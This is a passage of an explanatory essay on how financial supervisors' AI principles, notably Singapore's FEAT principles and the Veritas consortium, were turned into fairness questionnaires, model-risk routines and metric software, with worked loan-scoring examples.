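# From supervisory principles to assessment toolkits: how financial industry consortia made AI guidance testable, and what it means for frontier-model evaluation

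## Supervisory principles, model risk and industry consortia

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applications, flag suspicious payments and set premiums. The public authorities that supervise them have published what they expect of such systems, mostly as broad principles: AI should treat customers fairly, a senior person should answer for it, and staff should test it in proportion to the harm it could do. This principles-based guidance states an outcome and leaves the firm to decide how to reach it, usually without giving a formula or pass mark.

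In Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, groups of banks, insurers, technology companies and consultancies have worked on the material missing from supervisory principles. These groups are called industry consortia, and the regulator often convenes them. An assessment toolkit is the set of questionnaires, metrics, software or lists of controls that a firm can use to check an AI system against principles. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, now face a similar task. They have made broad promises about safety and need tests that show whether they have kept those promises.

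### How non-binding guidance acquires weight

A bank needs a licence from its supervisor to operate. The supervisor then examines the firms it has licensed and can act on the weaknesses it finds. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, distinguishes regulation from supervision in its monograph *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010). Regulation means writing enforceable rules, while supervision means monitoring a particular firm's finances, governance, controls and conduct.

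Non-binding guidance affects firms through supervision. According to *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how far a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of that firm. MAS uses these assessments partly to allocate its examiners' time, and it can set higher requirements for an individual institution. MAS can also set expectations through papers that rank below guidelines. It inspected data governance at several large banks in 2022 and 2023 and published its observations in May 2024. The legal publisher Chambers reports that MAS expects banks to compare themselves with that paper and close any gaps.

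The ladder of legal force in Singapore looks roughly like this:

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Penalties under the law |
| Subsidiary legislation | MAS, under powers in a statute | Has the force of law; a breach may be a crime |
| Notice or directive | MAS, for a class of firms or a single firm | Legally binding; a breach may be a crime |
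| Code | MAS | No crime in itself; private reprimand or public censure possible |
| Guideline | MAS | No crime or civil penalty; may count against the firm in MAS's risk assessment |
| Stand-alone principles, such as the 2018 FEAT principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency | MAS | No penalty of their own |
| Industry standard or toolkit | Firms, often with MAS in the room | None directly; it gains force if a contract or an examiner refers to it |

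The term "principle" can be confusing because it also describes a style of drafting, and a guideline can consist entirely of principles. The British and Canadian texts on model risk, for example, are written as principles but are at about the level of a guideline.

American agencies have gone further in making clear that their guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". So a bank may ignore the guidance, but if its models then fail, it will have to explain what it did instead. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks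 and their service providers had "relied heavily" on the earlier guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, which was not binding either.

### Why supervisors choose principles, and what firms then lack

Financial regulators set numerical limits when they can. The MAS monograph gives the example of a rule that capped housing loans at 80% of a property's value. The bank and the examiner can each calculate that ratio from the loan file and will get the same answer. There is no comparable ratio for whether an AI system is explainable enough.

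MAS also said that prescriptive rules are needed most where the industry's incentives conflict with the regulator's aims. Broad principles can work better where incentives align, practice varies widely between firms, and examiners cannot readily observe behaviour. The use of AI in finance is varied and hard to observe, but the incentives are mixed. A bank that lends on a bad credit score loses its own money, so it wants an accurate model about as much as its supervisor does. It has less to lose when the model wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, and it may never find out. By MAS's test, principles therefore look better suited to accuracy than to fairness.

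Fast-changing technology is another reason for broad wording. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, explains in its *Backgrounder* that its guideline on models applies to every type, whatever the technology, and prohibits no modelling approach. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the guideline as filling gaps left by a stalled Canadian AI bill. Broadly worded guidance can still exclude new technologies, though. The American agencies left generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of their 2026 guidance because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving".

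Another principle is proportionality, the idea that the effort a firm puts into managing a risk should match the size of the risk and of the firm. It long predates AI. In *Banking supervision*, a 2018 speech, Ong Chong Tee, then a deputy head of MAS, called it "not a new concept" in international banking rules. The clearest statement for models is in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks. Under these principles, a bank with few or simple models can keep a simpler list of models and use simpler criteria than a large bank, and within any bank the riskier models should get more rigorous and frequent checks.

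This leaves firms with decisions they do not always want. When Canadian institutions complained that OSFI's definition of a model was too broad, OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". They also asked whether low-risk uses such as marketing emails could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI added some clarification but left the decision to the institutions, saying they were "empowered to make risk-intelligent decisions" when they set risk ratings.

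Firms in Asia have made similar requests. In a response to MAS on operational risk rather than AI, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association asked for clarification that would let firms apply proportionality "in a structured and transparent manner" (ASIFMA, 2026). Its members disagreed about how much latitude they needed, and some non-banks wanted room to interpret the obligations in light of their own business models. Firms want flexibility, but they also want to know in advance that an examiner will accept how they use it.

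### Model risk management in working order

Banks had a routine for controlling models well before anyone wrote principles for AI. Model risk management is a firm's system for listing, rating, validating, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect in May 2027, covers the whole sequence. Consider a bank that wants to score applications for personal loans. Its model reads an applicant's income, debts and repayment record and returns a probability of default, and the bank declines anyone whose probability is above a cut-off. (Credit scoring is old territory for supervisors. American examiners had separate guidance on it from 1997 until April 2026, when OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew it; the OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

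The loan model first goes into an inventory. OSFI wants at least an identifier, a description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and an origin for every model a firm identifies. If the risk is more than negligible, the entry also includes data sources, known limitations, the names of the reviewer and approver, the next review date and the approved uses. If the marketing department later uses the loan score to decide who gets a credit-card offer, the inventory shows that nobody approved that use.

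The bank then rates the model's risk, which for AI is often called risk materiality. OSFI's factors include the size and growth of the loan book, the model's complexity and autonomy, and its effects on customers. A model that refuses loans without human review would presumably rate high. The rating measures inherent risk, meaning risk before any safeguards, so the bank cannot lower it by citing its controls. The rating determines how often reviewers examine the model, how much documentation the developers must provide and how senior the approver must be.

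Developers start with a written purpose for the model. They choose data and a method, then test the model on loans they held back, including some from a later period than the loans used to fit it. Credit data are inherently incomplete because the bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

Next, people who neither built nor own the model independently validate it, reviewing whether it is sound and fit for its purpose. The PRA says validators should have no stake in whether the bank approves the model, and suggests separate reporting lines and incentives to secure this. OSFI accepts reviewers from within the bank as well as objective third parties. The Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about a change. Without that standing, a junior validator who is right about the missing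 data on refused applicants may fail to persuade the head of lending to act.

The validator's report goes to an approver, often a committee, which can accept a flawed model if other measures compensate. It might approve the loan model only for small loans and send self-employed applicants to a human underwriter. Before launch, staff check that live data match the data the developers used.

The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use. Defaults can take a year or more to show up, so the bank also watches for earlier warning signs, such as a change in who is applying. If a threshold is breached, the model goes back for review. When the model is retired, OSFI expects the bank to keep it and its documents on file for a time as a benchmark or fallback, and to check what else depended on its scores.

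### From principle to judgement

Model risk management sets out who should check the bank's loan model and when, but leaves open much of what the check involves. Working out the rest takes a series of choices, here called translation, that leads from a principle to an interpretation, a question, a measure, a threshold, a piece of evidence and finally someone's judgement.

Take OSFI's principle that development data "should be suitable for the intended use". OSFI supplies part of the *interpretation* itself: the data should, among other things, represent the target population. The bank still has to decide in which respects. Suppose it settles on age. The *question* becomes whether the age mix of the development sample matches that of current applicants. For a *measure*, credit modellers often use the population stability index:

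PSI = Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the share of the development sample in age band i, aᵢ is the share of current applicants in that band, and the sum runs over all bands. The result is zero when the two mixes are identical. The *threshold* comes from a common rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means the population has hardly changed and a value above 0.25 means it has changed a lot.

Suppose that 10% of people in the development sample were under 30, 50% were between 30 and 50, and 40% were older, while current applicants split 30%, 45% and 25%. The index is about 0.30, so the model fails the 0.25 threshold. If an analyst merges the two younger bands, the index for the same people falls to about 0.10, at the edge of the range that raises no concern. The result depends on the analyst's choice of age bands, and supervisors chose neither the bands nor the threshold. OSFI expects firms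 to define thresholds for breaches and the PRA expects boards to set thresholds for acceptable performance, but both leave the numbers to the firm.

The *evidence* is whatever the bank files: the calculation, its date, the data behind it and who ran it. Much of this stays inside the firm. The PRA expects banks to assess themselves against its principles at least once a year, show the findings to their boards and be able to produce the assessments on request, but it does not routinely collect them. Finally, someone has to make a *judgement* about whether to rebuild the model, restrict it or carry on with closer monitoring when the index is 0.30, and an examiner may later disagree.

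Some principles skip stages on the way to becoming testable. The PRA expects a senior manager to take responsibility for model risk, which can be checked with a document naming that manager and needs little calculation. Other principles can lose some of their meaning when they are turned into tests. If "representative" is tested only by age band, a sample with hardly any self-employed borrowers can pass.

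### Who sits in a consortium

A large bank can make these choices alone, but firms also have reasons to make them together. The reasons differ, and public statements do little to distinguish them. For example, the MAS announcement of one Singapore toolkit in March 2026, republished by Mondo Visione, quotes a participant on "the responsible adoption of AI in finance", an aim any member could endorse. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from each member's position.

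Financial firms are the core members of these consortia. MindForge, the MAS-convened project behind that toolkit, began with banks and later added insurers and capital-markets companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. Such firms gain an interpretation of the principles that their peers share and the regulator has seen, which is the closest substitute for the clarification they keep requesting. Smaller firms also get methods they could not afford to develop, and all of the firms have an interest in a standard they can meet.

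Technology suppliers have a different problem. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, while the Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary. A supplier that sells one model to forty banks has good reason to prefer a single agreed list of questions to forty separate ones, and to prefer questions it can answer without disclosing its source code.

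Consultancies and other advisers bring staff who can draft guidance, and they can later sell help with applying it. The commercial interest is open. The law firm Hogan Lovells ends its account of the Singapore guidance with a list of the services it offers to firms that have to apply it.

MAS describes "co-creating regulations and standards" with industry as a way to take account of market realities. It also wants the industry to grow. In November 2026 it announced that a new body, the Future of Finance Institute, had begun work, starting with AI. MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026) gives the institute's aim as accelerating the adoption of new financial technologies. A regulator with that aim has some reason to favour a toolkit that makes AI easier to deploy, and may be slower to back one that would stop a deployment.

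MAS's 2010 account of shared responsibility included a role for consumers alongside firms and the regulator. A consortium of firms has no built-in role for consumers, so an applicant rejected by the loan model depends on the other members to ask whether the rejection was fair.

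## Singapore's FEAT principles and the Veritas fairness questionnaire

In April 2018 MAS set up a committee to write a guide to the responsible use of AI and data analytics in finance. The announcement, which Mondo Visione republished, described the members as thought leaders and practitioners who would "co-create" the guide. Its chairs were David Hardoon, MAS's chief data officer, and Hsieh Fu Hua, a co-founder of the finance firm PrimePartners, according to OpenGov Asia. MAS also consulted financial firms, trade associations, technology suppliers and academics, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore issues guidelines for use of AI and analytics in finance*. So people from the industry helped shape the principles before any consortium began turning them into tests.

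On 12 November 2018, MAS published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). They apply to artificial intelligence and data analytics, which the document shortens to AIDA. A month later, the consultancy PwC told its clients in *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) that the principles could serve as a rough blueprint for future regulation, and that firms should match their response to the materiality of the decisions their systems make.

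The full text of the principles appears in an annex to FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to finance. In shortened form they are:

| Group | No. | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: justifiability | 1 | Avoid systematically disadvantaging individuals or groups, unless it can justify the decisions |
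| | 2 | Justify its use of personal attributes as inputs |
| Fairness: accuracy and bias | 3 | Regularly review data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias |
| | 4 | Regularly review decisions so that models behave as designed and intended |
| Ethics | 5 | Keep its use of AIDA in line with its own ethical standards, values and codes |
| | 6 | Hold AIDA-driven decisions to at least the ethical standards of human ones |
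| Internal accountability | 7 | Have an appropriate internal authority approve the use of AIDA |
| | 8 | Answer for models it buys as well as models it builds |
| | 9 | Make management and the board aware of its use of AIDA |
| External accountability | 10 | Give people a way to ask about decisions, appeal against them and request a review |
| | 11 | Consider verified and relevant extra data that people supply for a review |
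| Transparency | 12 | Tell people, without waiting for them to ask, that it uses AIDA |
| | 13 | On request, explain which data it used about a person and how they affected the decision |
| | 14 | On request, explain what consequences the decision may have for that person |

Some of these principles are easy to turn into tests. A signed approval meets principle 7, and a notice on a bank's website mostly satisfies principle 12. Principle 5 holds a firm to its own code of conduct, so it is only as strict as that code. The right to appeal is vaguer, and PwC complained of "very little guidance" on when an appeal is justified or how detailed a review should be. The fairness principles were probably the hardest to test, and the consortium that MAS later convened started with them.

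### What the fairness principles leave open

The consortium labelled the four fairness principles F1 to F4. Under F1, AIDA-driven decisions should not leave anyone "systematically disadvantaged" unless the firm can justify those decisions. This exception is very important for credit models, which exist to treat some applicants worse than others. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), describes the problem as how to differentiate people by risk, which financial firms need to do to stay in business, without treating them unfairly.

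Suppose a bank refuses applicants under 25 at twice the rate of older ones because young borrowers in its records defaulted more often. The young applicants are at a disadvantage compared with all other applicants, but they may not be compared with older applicants who have the same income and repayment history. F1 doesn't specify which comparison to use or how large a difference must be to count as systematic. The bank could cite its default records as the justification, but F1 doesn't settle whether predictive accuracy is a good enough reason. PwC noticed this gap in 2018 and concluded that each firm's internal governance framework would have to define "justified".

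The other three principles also have gaps. F2 calls for the use of "personal attributes" to be justified but doesn't list any. F3 calls for data that are accurate and relevant, but a customer's shopping habits might help predict default and still seem to the customer too private for the bank to use. F4 looks the easiest to check, because the bank can compare a model's behaviour with its design documents, but a model designed to treat young applicants harshly would pass. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, writes that such questions have no single uncontested answer and can't be answered without ethical judgement. McCalman works at Gradient Institute, a research non-profit that helped design the Singapore assessment.

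Discrimination law contains a similar but more definite principle than F1. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) summarises the British and American rules. Under the UK's Equality Act, a practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. F1 also allows disadvantage only when it is justified, but the Act lists the protected characteristics, including age, race and sex, and gives a test for the justification, though it sets no statistical threshold.

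Under American employment law, it also matters whether the employer could have achieved the same result in a less discriminatory way. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a rule of thumb that one group's hiring rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. American lenders have worked under anti-discrimination laws for decades, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes their compliance programmes as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. F1 to F4 do not list protected groups, require a search for less harmful alternatives or give a numerical rule of thumb.

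### From promised metrics to a questionnaire

MAS launched the Veritas consortium in November 2019 to help firms check their systems against FEAT. According to the launch announcement, Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Partners Financial Industry to Create Framework* (2019), the consultancy EY worked with MAS on the framework and metrics. By May 2020 eight more members had joined, for a total of 25. Gradient Institute's *Singapore to establish AI framework for 'fairness' credit scoring metrics* lists MAS among the 25, along with DBS Bank, Standard Chartered, BNP Paribas, Bank of China and Microsoft.

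Two small teams did most of the work in the first phase. The Singapore bank UOB and the AI company Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs, part of the insurer IAG, worked on customer marketing. MAS chose credit scoring partly because it affects most customers of financial institutions, and marketing because MAS saw significant potential for AI there. The two uses raise different fairness problems. Rejected credit applicants know about the rejection and can appeal, but people left out of a marketing campaign may never learn that there was an offer.

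The original plan emphasised mathematics. In its May 2020 announcement, published by Mondo Visione as *Fairness Metrics” To Aid Responsible AI Adoption In Financial Services* (2020), MAS said the teams would develop "fairness metrics", and its chief fintech officer, Sopnendu Mohanty, spoke of "a mathematical way to validate" AI systems against the principles. *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative* (Corneille, 2021) reported that the consortium finished the first phase in January 2021 with two white papers and open-source code. The code calculates fairness metrics, and the bank chooses which one to use, but the central product was a set of 18 questions.

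According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022), MAS began by asking what a bank is "to actually do" if society demands that its AI be fair. A bank can use a formula to answer that only after someone has decided which people to compare and which outcomes matter, so the consortium wrote a procedure for making those decisions and recording the reasons.

### How an assessment runs

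The people who design, develop and operate a system answer the 18 questions. An independent assessor then reviews their answers and judges how far the system aligns with the fairness principles. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), a presentation by an MAS official, distinguishes between the system's developer, deployer and assessor. The developer and deployer may be different companies. A bank that buys its credit model, for example, would presumably need the supplier's help to answer questions about the training data.

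The questions fall into five parts, and a credit model shows what each involves:

- **Part A, objectives and context.** The owners describe what the system is for, whom it affects and what they would count as fair. They might want to keep defaults below 3% while giving creditworthy applicants the same chance of approval whatever their nationality.
- **Part B, bias in data and models.** They look for unintended bias, such as a shortage of foreign nationals in the loan records or past refusals by prejudiced loan officers.
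- **Part C, disadvantage.** They measure how the system's decisions or errors fall on different groups.
- **Part D, personal attributes.** They justify using inputs such as age or nationality.
- **Part E, monitoring.** They show how staff will notice if the system stops behaving as intended after launch.

*Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021), a commentary by two Singapore lawyers, explains that the business and fairness objectives set in Part A become the benchmark for judging the system and its trade-offs. If the system's owners fail to think of a group in Part A, they may never measure that group's outcomes in Part C.

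Li's presentation also sets out the order of work. Staff define the scope with the Part A questions, then adapt the questions in Parts B to E to the system. They gather the information, choose measures and metrics, and record their reasons for choosing them. The analysis produces a self-assessment report, and people inside the firm comment on it. Staff then address the comments and report the results. The last item in the diagram is "external reporting", but Jamieson and Lai stress that the methodology creates no regulatory obligations, so a bank can stop before reporting externally.

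The term "self-assessment" also suggests that the assessor may belong to the firm that profits from the system. Like a bank's in-house model validators, the assessor does appear to be separate from the team that built it.

A large bank may have hundreds of AI systems, so the designers scaled the depth of the assessment to risk. McCalman's suggested risk factors, such as complexity and autonomy, are much like OSFI's. A model that only informs future research might be exempt, a low-risk system might need only some of the questions, and the riskiest would need all of them. Banks could build this into model risk management, but existing reviews focus on financial harm to the bank and may overlook harm to customers. A marketing model that could lose the bank very little money might still steer thousands of customers into debt they can't afford.

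### Letting owners define fairness

The Veritas methodology does not require a particular definition of fairness. System owners "stake a claim" by stating their own fairness objective and how they will measure it, preferably while they are designing the system. They then supply evidence to convince the assessor that the system meets that objective.

McCalman defends this with an example from hiring. One employer uses gender quotas to offset discrimination, while another hides applicants' gender from the people hiring. Both can give reasoned arguments that their approach is fair, but the approaches produce different results. Choosing a fairness metric for an AI system means taking a side in the same kind of dispute. McCalman argues that no industry-wide questionnaire could list the right answer for every system, and no jurisdiction had required particular measures in particular circumstances,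 so the decision was left to the people responsible for the system.

Owners first work out what harms and benefits the system could cause and who would experience them, then derive measures from that analysis rather than picking a textbook formula. This can expose problems that a standard metric hides. Most standard metrics count all harms as equal, but losing a credit card is a nuisance to a rich customer and can be devastating to someone in financial trouble. McCalman acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of weighing one kind of harm or benefit against another, and that some effects, such as anguish, cannot be measured at all.

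This separates the question of whether the stated objective is fair from the question of whether the system meets it. An expert can answer the second question from the completed assessment. A made-up example shows how much that answer leaves out.

Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign nationals apply for loans. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank knows which applicants would repay, and that 900 of the citizens and 700 of the foreign nationals would. In both groups, its model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The bank therefore approves 830 citizens (810 + 20) and 690 foreign nationals (630 + 60). The same decisions exactly meet a stated objective of giving creditworthy applicants an equal chance of approval, but miss an objective of equal approval rates by 14 percentage points.

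An owner can take advantage of this because the methodology also covers existing systems, and someone assessing an existing model can calculate several metrics before deciding which one expresses the bank's idea of fairness. The written reasons for the choice offer some protection. So does the assessor, who judges alignment with F1 to F4 as a whole and could reject a self-serving objective. But the principles don't define "systematically disadvantaged" or "justified", so the assessor would struggle to win that argument against a determined business unit.

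McCalman argues that other people should examine the objective. Banks could share parts of the assessment with affected customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public, who could then criticise the owner's idea of fairness. This division of labour is reasonable and better than hiding an ethical choice inside a formula, but it works only if the bank shares the assessment.

The consortium could also have compromised between one compulsory metric and complete freedom by requiring every bank to check a minimum list of groups, or to look for a less harmful alternative before calling a disadvantage justified. Both ideas have precedents in the discrimination law that Yap and Lim describe. Either would still have left system owners many decisions, including whether to use different formulas for a marketing system and a credit model.

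The consortium's approach spread to related projects. APIX's *Global Veritas Challenge 2021* (2021) describes a follow-up competition in which software suppliers had to include the fairness objectives in their proposals.

### A simulated loan campaign

HSBC, Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs tried out the method on a simulated system that chooses which customers a bank should contact to market personal loans. The team considered the effects of the loans themselves, as well as the seemingly trivial harms of receiving an unwanted marketing call or missing one. If marketing leads someone to take a product they would not otherwise have bought, McCalman writes, the marketing system bears some responsibility for the product's effects on them. In the same way, a campaign that gets people to start smoking is responsible for some of the effects of smoking.

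For loans, this led the team to look at defaults. One of its measures was how much the campaign raised the default rate compared with "walk-in" customers, who came to the bank without any prompting. The team calculated this overall and for groups at particular risk. To see why both matter, suppose 4% of walk-in borrowers default in every group, while the figure for borrowers recruited by the campaign is 6% overall and 9% among foreign nationals. The campaign is associated with an extra two percentage points of default on average and an extra five for foreign nationals. (The comparison is imperfect, since people who walk in may differ from people who respond to a call. A randomly chosen group of customers whom the bank deliberately does not contact would give a cleaner baseline.)

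The issue is sharper for a common type of marketing system called an uplift model, which estimates how much a call changes a customer's behaviour:

uplift = P(takes a loan if called) − P(takes a loan if not called)

A customer with a 30% chance of borrowing after a call and a 28% chance without one has an uplift of two percentage points. Another with chances of 12% and 2% has an uplift of ten points. A bank trying to increase sales would call the second customer, even though the first is much more likely to borrow. The model therefore selects people who would otherwise have stayed out of debt, and these are the people the marketing system is responsible for under McCalman's rule. The consortium's later software includes a demonstration with an uplift model for loan calls, according to PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*.

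Jamieson and Lai report that foreign nationals had historically had a lower approval rate for loans. A marketing model that learned from those records could put them at a further disadvantage. One remedy in the case study was to use a different score threshold for selecting foreign nationals.

The team found that removing nationality from the model would raise the rejection rate for foreign nationals. A plausible reason is that the system would then invite more foreign nationals who wanted to borrow but were unlikely to pass the bank's credit checks. The team concluded that using nationality was justified because it helped the system meet the objectives in Part A, and that this satisfied both F1 and F2.

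The reasoning is sensible, and it usefully corrects the idea that removing a sensitive attribute makes a model fair. But "justified" in this case comes to mean that an attribute serves the objectives the owner has set, so F2 becomes largely a test of consistency. The result also depends on the measure chosen. A bank can lower the rejection rate among foreign nationals by inviting fewer of them, including people who would have qualified. An owner who tracked only rejections would record an improvement and might miss a new harm that tracking offers to creditworthy foreign nationals could reveal.

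In the case study, HSBC also proposed monitoring the system by analysing it for significant shifts before each campaign, checking its output during the campaign, and having senior managers review the results afterwards. It is less clear who would investigate why foreign nationals had a lower approval rate. That question concerns the bank's lending policy, which reviewers of the marketing system could easily take as given.

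### The missing assessments

The published case studies used synthetic or open data because the real information was too sensitive. A full assessment reveals a system's objectives, priorities and performance as well as the profiles of the bank's customers. Competitors could use some of this, and privacy law may protect some of it. McCalman says the banks on the team assessed similar systems internally to make sure the published examples were realistic.

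Synthetic data are fine for teaching the method, but they are weaker evidence that it finds unfairness in a working bank, because whoever creates the data also decides what biases they contain. Real records have unplanned gaps, and the staff answering the questions may want a product launch to go ahead. HSBC's (2021) statement celebrating the end of the first phase gave no results from its internal assessments.

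McCalman of Gradient Institute hoped institutions would "begin to publish some or all" of their assessments so that the wider community could comment, and the institute's *Enabling financial institutions to evaluate AI for ethical outcomes* repeats the hope. No bank is known to have published an assessment of one of its own live systems. The consortium published further case studies in 2022, but these were worked examples for an industry project, not banks' accounts of how they treat their customers.

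Confidentiality only partly explains this lack of disclosure. A bank could publish its fairness objective, its metric and its reasons for choosing them while keeping its customer records and model private. That would give outsiders much of what they need to judge whether the objective is fair. Yap and Lim propose similar disclosure for companies in general. Under their plan, a company would also report its trade-offs and any methods it used to reduce bias, which they argue would reveal little or nothing about the model. If the company withheld its dataset, an independent auditor would examine the data and publish a report.

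Yap and Lim use the Apple Card to show why a bank might benefit from a fairness report. David Heinemeier Hansson, a technology entrepreneur, complained that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator found no breach of fair-lending law but flagged problems with transparency and communication. Yap and Lim argue that a fairness report could have reduced those problems. However, a report can also give critics specific numbers to attack, and a voluntary scheme gives a bank little reason to go first.

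MAS was better placed than the public to see what firms were doing. According to DataGuidance's *MAS reviews implementation of fairness principles in use of AI* (2022), MAS published a review in June 2022 of how certain institutions had applied the fairness principles, covering both their policies and their actual use of AI. MAS's later draft guidelines on AI risk call for financial institutions to have a definition of "fair" outcomes and corresponding controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

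## How the Veritas software measures fairness

In Part C of the Veritas questionnaire, the owners of an AI system measure how its decisions and errors differ between groups. The consortium also published open-source software for these calculations. In 2021 it had separate code for credit scoring and marketing, according to Li's slides. In February 2022 it released a single package, the Veritas Toolkit, which The Asian Banker credits to the consultancy Accenture and Bank of China, with support from BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB. MAS announced version 2.0 in June 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023).

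The questionnaire leaves owners to define fairness, but a program needs two groups to compare, a formula for measuring the gap between them, and a threshold for an acceptable gap.

### What the analyst supplies

The toolkit's documentation on PyPI, a public index of Python software, includes a credit-scoring example. For each past borrower, the analyst loads the true outcome (whether they repaid), the model's prediction, and the probability behind it. The example also includes the training data and the model itself, which the toolkit uses to explain decisions.

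The analyst then names a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group for each attribute. In the example, the attributes are sex and marital status, and people coded 1 are privileged while those coded 2 are unprivileged. In the example for PyPI's version 1.0, the developers first merged two other marital-status codes into code 1, so the software compared people coded 2 with everyone else. A different grouping could give a different result, as with the age bands in a population stability index.

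The bank describes its concerns about fairness in four settings. In the version 2.0.2 example, `fair_concern` is "eligible", `fair_priority` is "benefit", `fair_impact` is "normal" and `fair_threshold` is 80. If the user doesn't name a fairness metric, the toolkit selects a primary one.

The documentation does not give the rule that links these settings to a metric. The version 1.0 example pairs "eligible" and "benefit" with equal opportunity, a metric that compares how often people who deserve a loan get one, but the developers specified that metric by hand and set the threshold at 0.43. The 80 is presumably a percentage. The 0.43 could be a ratio or a gap between two rates, and either way it would allow very large differences. The documentation explains neither number, so a bank that wants to know how the toolkit produced its result has to read the source code.

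A related tool, Singapore's general AI testing software AI Verify, has a clearer guide to choosing a metric. The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the software, asks users whether fairness means equal representation, correct predictions or wrong predictions; which people they are most concerned about; and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the foundation's example, an employer screening job applicants cares most that qualified people get offers, and keeps a human in the process. These answers lead to "true positive rate parity", another name for equal opportunity.

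The foundation's list of metrics swaps the definitions of false-negative and false-positive parity. A lender who followed it literally to protect creditworthy applicants would instead compare errors among applicants who would later default.

### One set of loans, two verdicts

The toolkit's first function, `evaluate`, calculates all the toolkit's performance and fairness metrics, puts them in a table and highlights the primary ones. Four common fairness metrics show why the choice of primary metric matters. Let D = 1 if the bank approves a loan and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay it, and let G be the applicant's group.

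- **Selection-rate parity**, also called demographic parity, holds when the bank approves the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- **Equal opportunity** holds when people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- **False-positive-rate parity** holds when people who would default have the same chance of approval: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).
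- **Predictive parity** holds when approved borrowers are equally likely to repay: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

In an invented example, group A has 600 applicants, 480 of whom would repay. The bank approves 450 of them, including 432 who would repay. Group B has 400 applicants, 240 of whom would repay. The bank approves 220 of them, including 204 who would repay.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
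|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 450/600 = 75% | 220/400 = 55% | 0.73 |
| Approval rate among repayers | 432/480 = 90% | 204/240 = 85% | 0.94 |
| Approval rate among defaulters | 18/120 = 15% | 16/160 = 10% | 0.67 |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 432/450 = 96% | 204/220 = 93% | 0.97 |

If the bank requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the model fails on selection rates but passes on equal opportunity. The result depends on the metric, as it did in the earlier example of loans to citizens and foreign nationals.

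The result for defaulters is harder to interpret. People who would default are more likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. That could favour group A or harm it, since those borrowers end up with debts they can't repay.

### Why the metrics conflict

The bank can't fix this by building a model that satisfies every metric. A group's selection rate depends on how many of its members would repay:

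selection rate = r × (approval rate among repayers) + (1 − r) × (approval rate among defaulters)

Here r is the share of applicants who would repay, which is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Suppose the bank adjusts its model to match group A on both error measures, so that it approves 90% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in group B. Group B's selection rate is then 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, or 60%, still below group A's 75%. Predictive parity also fails, because 90% of approved applicants in group B would repay (216 of 240), compared with 96% in group A.

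If the bank required both equal selection rates and equal opportunity, it would have to approve 300 people in group B, of whom 216 would repay and 84 would default. At present it approves 16 defaulters in that group. More than a quarter of the group's loans would default, which would hurt the bank and probably hurt the borrowers more.

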